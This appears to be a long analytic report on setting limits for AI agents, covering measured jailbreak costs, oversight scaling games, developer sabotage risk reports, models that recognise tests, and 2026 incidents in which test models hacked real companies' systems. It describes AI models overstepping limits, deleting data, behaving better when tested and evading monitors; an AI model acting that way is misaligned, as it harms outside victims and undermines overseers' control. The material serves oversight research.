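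Redwood Research considers credibility the main obstacle to making deals with AIs. Developers sometimes train models on invented facts, and an AI that has revealed its aims can't force anyone to pay. If an AI values a payment at $5,000 but thinks it has only a 20% chance of receiving it, losing the deal is a penalty of about $1,000. If a forgery costs $200 and the monitor catches 90% of forgeries, the incentive limit is then $11,000, compared with $47,000 if the AI fully trusted the promise.

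Unlike an ordinary fine, a delayed payment lets the AI lose money even if the monitor misses the deception at the time. Suppose the monitor catches only 10% of sabotage in research that is hard to check. With the same $1,000 penalty, the incentive limit is $333. If the AI correctly expects investigators to find half of what the monitor missed later on, the limit rises to $833.

All these figures assume that someone can express what the AI wants in dollars. Small deals with immediate payment, which Redwood Research recommends for building trust, could also test whether a model changes its behaviour for a reward. Without such evidence for a particular model, the cautious assumption is that F is zero.

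The incentive limit is then c/(1 − p), or $2,000 in the purchasing example, regardless of the size of the developer's bond. A company that mistakenly counted a developer's $5,000 bond as the agent's own penalty would set the limit at $47,000.

The bond should be added to the exposure limit instead. A bond that pays the first $5,000 of any loss raises the purchasing example's exposure limit from $10,000 to $15,000, because the company itself still loses at most $10,000.

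On orders between $2,000 and $15,000, the company can afford the expected loss, but a misaligned agent still profits from trying. The surety, which pays out on the bond, bears part of that risk. On $15,000 orders, an agent that attempted fraud every time would cost the surety an average of $500 per order. If the surety assumed that the agent would attempt fraud on only one order in a hundred, it would expect to lose $5 per order. It can't tell from a clean claims record which figure is right, because a patient agent's record would be clean too. Before covering orders above $2,000, it would therefore need to have people test the monitor by trying to get past it.

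## Experiments: what it costs to defeat the safeguards on AI models

Governments, developers and researchers pay skilled people to attack the safeguards on AI models, and they record how long it takes and what it costs. These tests are the nearest thing to a measured deception cost for AI. The safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and adding separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is any method that gets a harmful answer past them. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests of a given kind, so an attacker can reuse it.

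### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

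At $100 an hour, the expert's time cost about $17 for the first model and $700 for the second. Under the plain rule, no one should rely on even the stronger safeguards to protect anything worth more than about $700 to an attacker.

The 40-fold difference arose partly because the expert could use a publicly known weakness on the first model but had to develop a new attack on the second. If someone published that attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

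The time also depends on what the attacker asks for. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the group that simulates attacks), reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The newest figure, from May 2026, doesn't clearly continue the upward trend. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is slightly less than the seven hours in the earlier test, but that test covered biology, which developers often defend more heavily than hacking.

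An overseer can't infer the deception cost from a model's capability. The institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, or about a tenth of the variation explained). The developer's investment in safeguards mattered much more. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to defeat, according to Davies.

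### Prizes for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic has offered prizes to outsiders who defeat its classifiers, the programs that screen the inputs and outputs of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first programme, in which participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the results of an eight-level public challenge that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025.

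| Programme | Participants | Effort | Top prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First programme | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | $20,000 | $55,000 paid to four teams, one universal jailbreak |

Unclaimed prizes are usually hard to interpret because nobody knows how hard people tried, but Anthropic had an estimate of the effort. The first group spent an average of 16 hours each, and their combined time would have cost $300,000 at $100 an hour, 20 times the top prize. In the public challenge, one team claimed the $20,000 prize within a week, so the search presumably cost that team less than $20,000. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It now runs a permanent programme.

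Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If the purchasing company's monitor improved by the same amount, the incentive limit for a forgery that costs $200 and carries no penalty would rise from about $230 to about $4,500.

That calculation works only if the attacker's methods are no better than the average method in the test. The winning team in the public challenge had one method that passed all eight levels, so for that team the detection probability was close to zero. A monitor that stops 95% of the attacks in a test can therefore miss nearly every attack from someone who has found a method that works.

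### A price in dollars

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put a dollar price on this search in *AI Security Leaderboard*. In July 2026 their organisation, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four leading models against 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 assembled by an expert. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

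| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. An attacker with that expert's experience would usually find a universal attack on the first or second try, while a random searcher would need about 16 tries on average.

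The price also depends on how the researchers define it. The $58 is the total spent on attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain, the cheapest of the five. Timm and colleagues also estimated what a single attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable. This method gives near-identical jailbreaks less weight than distinct ones and includes the cost of about 100 test requests to confirm each promising candidate. The cyber price under this method is $206, the highest of the four domains in which the researchers found a universal jailbreak for Grok.

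The attacker's testing strategy makes an even larger difference. On Gemini's cyber domain, an attacker who first tries each candidate on eight requests spends an estimated $581, compared with $6,200 for running the full test on every candidate. The lower figure is the correct deception cost because an attacker can choose the cheaper strategy.

Even that price may be an overestimate. When people checked a sample of responses, they found the automated judge had missed 24% of the successful attacks but had counted only 2% of the failures as successes. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. On the other hand, the price is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so someone starting from nothing would have to spend more.

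### Outside attackers and inside agents

All these figures are for outside attackers who want a model to give a harmful answer, not for an AI agent deceiving its own overseer. A company therefore can't use $58 or $14,000 as c, the deception cost in the incentive limit for its purchasing agent.

The agent's cost could be higher or lower than an outsider's. A company can shut its agent off after the first forged quotation, whereas an outsider can often open a new account after a refusal and try again. But the agent has seen hundreds of real quotations and may have learned which ones the monitor flags, and its work uses computation rather than an expert's paid time. Testing the agent may not settle the question, since it could deliberately underperform.

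The figures are more relevant to the separate limit that deals with outsiders who try to take over an agent through prompt injection. The company would still need to measure the cost of getting a false order past its whole system, because getting a chatbot to answer a forbidden question is a different task.

### A weaker AI checking a stronger one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study the overseer's problem more directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to prevent it, to find out how the overseer's chance of winning changes as the models on each side become more capable.

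In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer by discussing and voting. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who can't see the source text picks one. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to contain it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the AI escaped.

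The researchers scored skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the monitor's rating in a game is M and its opponent's is A, the monitor's expected chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + 10^((A − M)/400)).

A monitor wins 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. In every game, each model received one rating as a monitor and another as an opponent. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

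| Game | Opponent's skill as models improve | Monitor's skill as models improve | Forecast success with a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Stays flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stays about flat | Rises | 9.4% |

The last column extrapolates to a 400-point gap from lines that the researchers fitted to their results. The strongest and weakest models they used were only 274 points apart. The forecast also allows for a chain of monitors, in which a weak trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each give a 49% chance overall. The researchers picked the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

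The forecast of 51.7% for Debate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin, even though it makes Debate look like the most promising game. In the other games, a monitor that acted at random would almost never win, so the percentages are hard to compare across games.

### Forecasting the detection probability

A company could use such lines to estimate how well its present monitor would do against a more capable agent. Suppose the monitor now catches 90% of bad orders, so the odds of catching one are 9 to 1. Let the agent's general rating rise by d points, and let s be the number of points its deception skill gains for each point of general rating. If the monitor stays the same, the new odds are

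9 × 10^(−sd/400).

The table uses illustrative slopes and gives the incentive limit for a $200 forgery with no penalty.

| Gain in deception skill per general point | Agent 200 points stronger | Agent 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90%, limit $2,000 | 90%, limit $2,000 |
| 1 | 74%, limit $770 | 47%, limit $380 |
| 2 | 47%, limit $380 | 8%, limit $218 |

With a slope of zero, as in Debate, a more capable agent is no better at deception and the limit doesn't change. With a slope of 2, the same 400-point improvement cuts the limit by almost 90%. A company therefore needs to measure the slope for its own kind of work before it upgrades its agent, because it can't determine which row applies from an overall capability score.

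Upgrading the monitor along with the agent may not be enough. Suppose both models gain 200 general points, but each point adds one point to the agent's deception skill and only half a point to the monitor's detection skill. The detection probability then falls from 90% to 83.5%, and the limit to about $1,200. In Mafia, monitors improved faster than their opponents, so upgrading both sides would help the monitor.

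In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because they were better at writing a harmful function that worked. They were no better at hiding the function once it worked. Each failure to write a working function counted as a win for the monitor, so an overseer who took the monitor's win rate as p would overestimate the chance of catching a working attack. The overseer might also mistake stronger agents' better programming for better deception.

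The researchers also instructed the models to deceive, and an agent with its own reasons to deceive might try harder than one playing a role. The models they used are now well behind the best ones, and current models may follow different trends.

### One search, many uses

The cost of deceiving an overseer can fall quickly after a test, even if the test measured it accurately, because an attacker who has found a working method can reuse it. If finding the method costs $10,000 and it works 1,000 times before the overseer fixes the weakness, the search costs $10 per use.

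| Uses before the fix | Search cost per use |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $10 |

Each use may also have its own cost. If every forged quotation takes another $5 of computation, the average cost never falls below $5 per use. After 1,000 uses it is $15, still far less than the original $10,000. As with a flaw that lets attackers into every copy of a program, a purchasing company should compare the $10,000 with the combined value of all the orders an attacker could get through before the fix.

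The limit therefore depends partly on how quickly the weakness is fixed. If a company places 50 orders a day and takes 20 days to notice and fix a weakness, an attacker can exploit it on up to 1,000 orders, and the cost of finding it justifies a limit of only $10 per order. If the company takes two days, the same cost justifies a limit of $100 per order. Developers can update a model that runs on their own computers, but they can't fix open-weight models that other people have already downloaded, so attackers may be able to keep exploiting a weakness in those indefinitely.

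One attacker can spend $10,000 finding a way past a model's safeguards and then publish it, which lets everyone else use it for free. An overseer who measures the cost of finding a new method should therefore check regularly whether someone has already published one.

### The price of computation

The search also gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, computation that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two years.

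The rate varies with the task and with how new the capability is. It was 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of a given level of performance fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Under these estimates, the $10,000 search would cost between $130 and $2,100 after a year, so a company could not keep using last year's figure.

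Only the computing part of the cost falls this fast. If $6,000 of the search is an expert's time and $4,000 is computation, a 13-fold fall in the cost of computation lowers the total to about $6,300. The expert's time keeps the total high only while the search needs an expert. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As software takes over more of the work, more of the total will fall with the price of computation.

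Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to attacks, since a model that answers science questions for a thirteenth of the price may not reduce the price of finding jailbreaks by as much. Safeguards can improve too, as the institute's comparison of two models showed. But those improvements don't help a safeguard that nobody has updated, while its attackers can use the newest models.

A company should therefore set its limit by the deception cost it expects on the date of the next test. If the whole $10,000 is spent on computation and that cost falls 13-fold a year, the company should assume $770 for a limit that has to last a year, but could assume about $5,300 if it tests every quarter. It should also divide the cost by the number of times the method can be used, since a $770 method used 1,000 times costs 77 cents per use.

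### What 300 clean trials can show

When every attack in a test fails, the overseer still needs an estimate of how often one might succeed. Suppose the monitor misses a share q of attacks. The chance that it catches all n attacks in a test is (1 − q)^n, provided that the trials are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

For small q, the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the bound is roughly

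q = 3/n.

After 300 trials with no successes, the overseer can justify assuming a miss rate of 1%, but no lower. The true rate may well be 0.1% or zero, but the test can't show that. The table applies this bound to the purchasing monitor, again with a $200 forgery and no penalty, and assumes that each trial needs a new forgery.

| Trials without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Incentive limit per order | Cost of the trials |
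|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $200,000 | $600,000 |

The trials always cost three times the limit they support. That may be worthwhile for a company that places thousands of large orders, but not for one that needs a single exception. Even one miss in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6% and lowers the limit to about $12,700.

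The trials must also be independent. If 300 forged quotations are minor variations on ten ideas, the monitor may catch or miss every variation of an idea. The test is then closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without a miss only support the claim that the miss rate is below about 26%.

Timm and colleagues used the same rule to calculate the lower price bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, then at 95% confidence no more than about 0.3% of that pool is, and a random searcher would need at least 330 tries on average. The price is also an average, so if it were exactly $14,200, their more precise figure, one searcher in ten would still succeed for less than $1,500.

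### Why adaptive opponents break the bound

The bound applies to attacks drawn at random from the same pool as the test. FAR.AI's pool contained more than 100 million combinations. At a rate of 0.3%, a pool that size could contain 300,000 universal jailbreaks that the test missed, and an attacker needs only one. The attacker can also use a method from outside the pool. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreaks for that model.

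An adaptive opponent also learns from each refusal. If the monitor stops a forged quotation because the supplier's address is wrong, the next one will have the right address. The hundredth attempt is much more likely to succeed than the first, so early failures provide little evidence about later attempts. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study showing that the choice of attacks can make a monitor's test results misleading. A thousand more trials of the same kind would narrow the bound but would not fix this problem.

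It makes more sense to let skilled attackers adapt during the test and count their hours instead of their attempts. If success is equally likely in every hour, n hours without success imply, with 95% confidence, that the expected time to success is at least n/3 hours. For the 3,000 hours in Anthropic's first programme, that gives a minimum of 1,000 hours, or $100,000 at $100 an hour. But attackers become more likely to succeed as they learn, so the true figure could be lower. The result also applies only to that version of the safeguards and to attackers as skilled as the participants.

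Suppose the purchasing company's testers attack its monitor for 300 hours without getting a bad order through. By the rule, the expected search is at least 100 hours, or $10,000 at the testers' rates. An attacker who finds a method that the monitor misses can keep using it until someone notices the fraud, so the company should assume a detection probability of zero until then. The incentive limit then reduces to the plain rule, and the orders placed before the fraud is noticed should total no more than $10,000. That total should be lower still if an AI agent can do the 100 hours of work for less than the testers charge.

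## Developers' risk assessments and the agent incidents of 2026

Hired attackers can test how hard it is for outsiders to get past a model's safeguards, but not whether the model itself would deceive its overseers. Anthropic addresses that question in a series of risk reports on its Claude models. In 2026 it also discovered that some of those models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests, in one case about seven months before the discovery.

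### The case that a model could not do great harm unnoticed

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, a pilot covering the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* gives Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating. The report covers eight routes to catastrophe, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code, escape from Anthropic's computers and interference in government decisions.

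Anthropic gave an unredacted copy to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The table summarises Anthropic's four general claims and the verdicts in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
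| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Its limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under existing security and monitoring | Significant issues | Yes |

An overseer who accepted this argument could allow much higher stakes than under the exposure limit, which assumes that the agent attempts harm at every opportunity. Anthropic's claims about training and goals bring in another factor, the chance h that the model is misaligned at all. The expected loss is then h(1 − p)S, and the ceiling on the stakes becomes

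S ≤ R/(h(1 − p)).

The purchasing agent's exposure limit was $10,000, based on a tolerated loss of $1,000 and a monitor that caught 90% of bad orders. If there were a 1% chance that the agent was misaligned, the limit would rise to $1 million.

Both h and p depend on the claim that METR is unsure about. If a model can hide its goals from the assessment, a clean result is weak evidence that h is low, and the model would probably also evade a monitor more often. If h were 10% and p only 50%, the ceiling would be $20,000, a fiftieth of the earlier figure.

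METR had several reasons for doubt. Much of the evidence came from artificial scenarios, which the model may have recognised as tests. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not do too much on its own. Anthropic had also made little effort to bring out the model's full ability to disguise its reasoning, for instance through extra training. In one test, when told to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, Opus 4.6 did so significantly better than earlier models. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

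METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence isn't available before release, and a misaligned model that waited to act would produce the same record. METR also could not have known that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems during a test in January 2026, because Anthropic discovered this only in August.

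In another part of its February 2026 reporting, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion.

### Ratings without numbers

Anthropic states these conclusions in words, without probabilities. METR pointed out that the company never specified how often a model would have to misbehave for the behavior to count as evidence of dangerous goals.

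The August 2026 Risk Report is more formally structured. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers how likely it is to exist, how likely it is to lead to catastrophe and how likely the company is to stop it in time. But it rates these factors with terms such as "low" and "somewhat low", which leave a wide range of results. Three low factors multiply to 0.1% if "low" means 10%, but to 0.0008%, which is 125 times smaller, if it means 2%.

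Much of the August argument depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they could deliberately undermine oversight without Anthropic noticing. If that is right, the company can treat the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that sabotage is rare. In effect, Anthropic is claiming that its monitors are too hard for its current models to deceive, but it doesn't estimate how hard that is or how soon a better model could do it.

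Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating was still "low" in September, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with a "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But he also described such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data without saying in advance what result would change the rating.

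An overseer can't calculate a limit from a rating of "low". The change in August was still useful, because it gave any company that had relied on the earlier rating a reason to reconsider what it let its agent do.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's argument depends on models behaving in tests roughly as they do in real work. When a model can tell tests from real work, even many tests that find no problems may be weak evidence, as the economic models of testing showed.

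In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model recognizes tests at a significant rate but does not always mention that it is being tested. Searching a model's written reasoning for such remarks will therefore miss some cases. Anthropic also uses tools that interpret the model's internal activity.

Anthropic applied such tools to Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. An investigator examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, where cheema (2026) objects that the company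 did not estimate whether recognising a test made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. On a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with more safeguards) took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

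If an overseer saw only the 7% rate and limited the size of orders in inverse proportion to it, the limit would be almost five times as large as the 34% rate justifies. The error is smaller if the model recognises the audit only some of the time. Suppose the model recognises 43% of the test tasks and misbehaves in 7% of those, but misbehaves in 34% of the rest. The audit would show about 22%, while the rate in real use is 34%.

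An overseer could correct for the effect of recognising a test if it always made a model behave better by a known amount. But in the cybersecurity tests of 2026, models that described their surroundings as simulated went on to do real harm.

### Four simulated attacks on real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and announced three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

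All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find information hidden on another machine. The instructions described a fictional target and told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products, which is normal in such tests. None of the instructions listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

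| Model | What happened outside the test | How the model treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort the task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | It copied a company's user data and deleted records | It recognised a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise |
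| Mythos 5 | Fifteen outside systems installed its malicious software, and it entered a security company's database | It mostly said that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | It entered accounts belonging to unrelated third parties | It decided that the internet was a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped |

Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations in the July announcement had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic could not reach the third at that point.

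Finding the incidents took several searches. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, but it missed the set that contained the January case. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes their behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even though this could cause harm.

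The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. At one point in the transcript, adding clues that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said so from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on in about 45% of replays with or without the clues. When told outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

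A reminder of the rules worked well for a short time. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when it had just read the message, but in only 40% after three more turns of its own work. Overseers of long-running agents therefore shouldn't assume that an instruction given at the start will still restrain the agent at the end.

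Anthropic's pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe. The company has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These newer models took such actions only after saying that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result may not predict what they would do to a real target. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

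Other organisations had similar cases. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

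### A limit for agents that hide nothing

A properly isolated test has stakes close to zero because nothing the model does can affect anyone outside it. The mistake in these tests was to assume isolation without making sure of it. Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't cut the connection, just as Knight Capital's position limit did not stop any orders. An exposure limit of zero would have been right for these tests, but enforcing it required a closed network.

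The losses also fell on outsiders. An overseer that counts only its own possible losses may see little risk even in a test with an open network connection. The three incidents announced in July involved six of about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500. If each of those six runs had cost its victims $1 million, the total loss would have been $6 million, or an average of about $43 across all the runs. A check that reliably kept the network closed would have been worth up to $43 per run to everyone affected, but nothing to a developer that assumed the stakes were zero.

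A limit based on deception cost would not have addressed this harm. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four cases, so making the monitors harder to fool would have given the models no reason to act differently.

The exposure limit suits these cases better because it applies equally to reckless and scheming agents. Nobody stopped these runs in time, so the detection probability was effectively zero and only lower stakes would have offered protection.

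Better monitors might have helped. Anthropic later found that its new live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The hacking safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic has studied in depth. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. These results come from incidents Anthropic already knew about, so the monitors may do less well on unfamiliar ones.

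The absence of concealment in these four cases does not prove that the models were honest. When Anthropic questioned copies of Mythos 5 about the possible harm, their answers were contradictory. They acknowledged it in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers this effect small and did not find that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Still, an overseer who stopped accounting for deception cost because of these cases would be unprepared for a model that did try to hide its actions.

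### Stronger models that stay inside the company

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

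OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins during training. It said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no measurements of how often the models escaped control, so it is not a sound basis for estimating a detection probability. But the incidents support Anthropic's point about internal use. One of the four models was a research model that the company did not intend to release, and it still entered outsiders' accounts. An unreleased model may also have access to the developer's code, computers and safety research, which are involved in several of the eight routes to catastrophe in the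 sabotage report. Not selling a model removes the risk from customers' use but not the risk from this internal access.

One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, the deception cost for such a model would be close to zero, and so would the incentive limit with no penalty. The overseer would then have to rely on restrictions that hold even if the model deceives every monitor, such as a closed network or an account with little money.

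### Whether competition restrains misaligned agents

Some of the employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The pursuit of profit can also restrain misaligned agents, since a firm earns less when its agent spends computing power on something other than its assigned work. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) examines how strong that restraint is.

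In Pinter's model, every firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, for example passing performance tests without solving the underlying problem. It values both the firm's expected profit and its score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. The agent diverts capacity b up to the point where

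mΠ′ = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Π′ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work, and m is the share of profit the owner can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide loss. The right-hand side is the extra score from diverting one more unit. A higher ψ means the agent gives the score more weight, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion becomes less rewarding.

Suppose ψ is 20, b₀ is 1 and there is no risk of a common loss, so m is 1. If a unit of useful work brings in $4 of extra profit, the agent diverts 4 units. When agents across the economy divert capacity, firms have less use for workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. If the extra profit rises to $5, the agent diverts only 3 units, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

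But diversion also makes a common loss more likely. Suppose the economy now has a 40% chance of losing half its output, which lowers m to 0.8. Useful work then brings in an expected $4 again, and diversion rises back to 4 units. The risk of a common loss makes diversion more attractive to the agent because the loss reduces the firm's income but not the agent's score. The economy can therefore have one equilibrium with little diversion and high profits, and another with a lot of diversion and low profits.

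Owners may also invest too much in AI, because each one considers how its own agent will behave but ignores how its investment adds to the risk for everyone else. In Pinter's model of a single-sector economy, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity can therefore make people better off. This doesn't always hold with two sectors. In one example, expanding AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software agents then do more useful work and diversion falls overall, so in that case owners invest too little.

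More verification does not automatically help either. If all firms spend more on it, their agents do more useful work, which offsets part of the gain by raising wages and making further useful work less profitable. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can reduce both diversion and the common risk without reducing useful production. A single purchasing company that pays for a better monitor doesn't change wages across the economy, so it can expect the full reduction in its own agent's diversion.

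Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium in which agents divert relatively little capacity, and the common risk adds little to that diversion. More pessimistic scenarios lead to much larger losses. Pinter presents this as exploratory, and the models' answers can't replace measurements of how much capacity real agents divert. The result also depends on agents caring about their firm's profit, because an agent that valued only its score would divert all its capacity regardless of wages.
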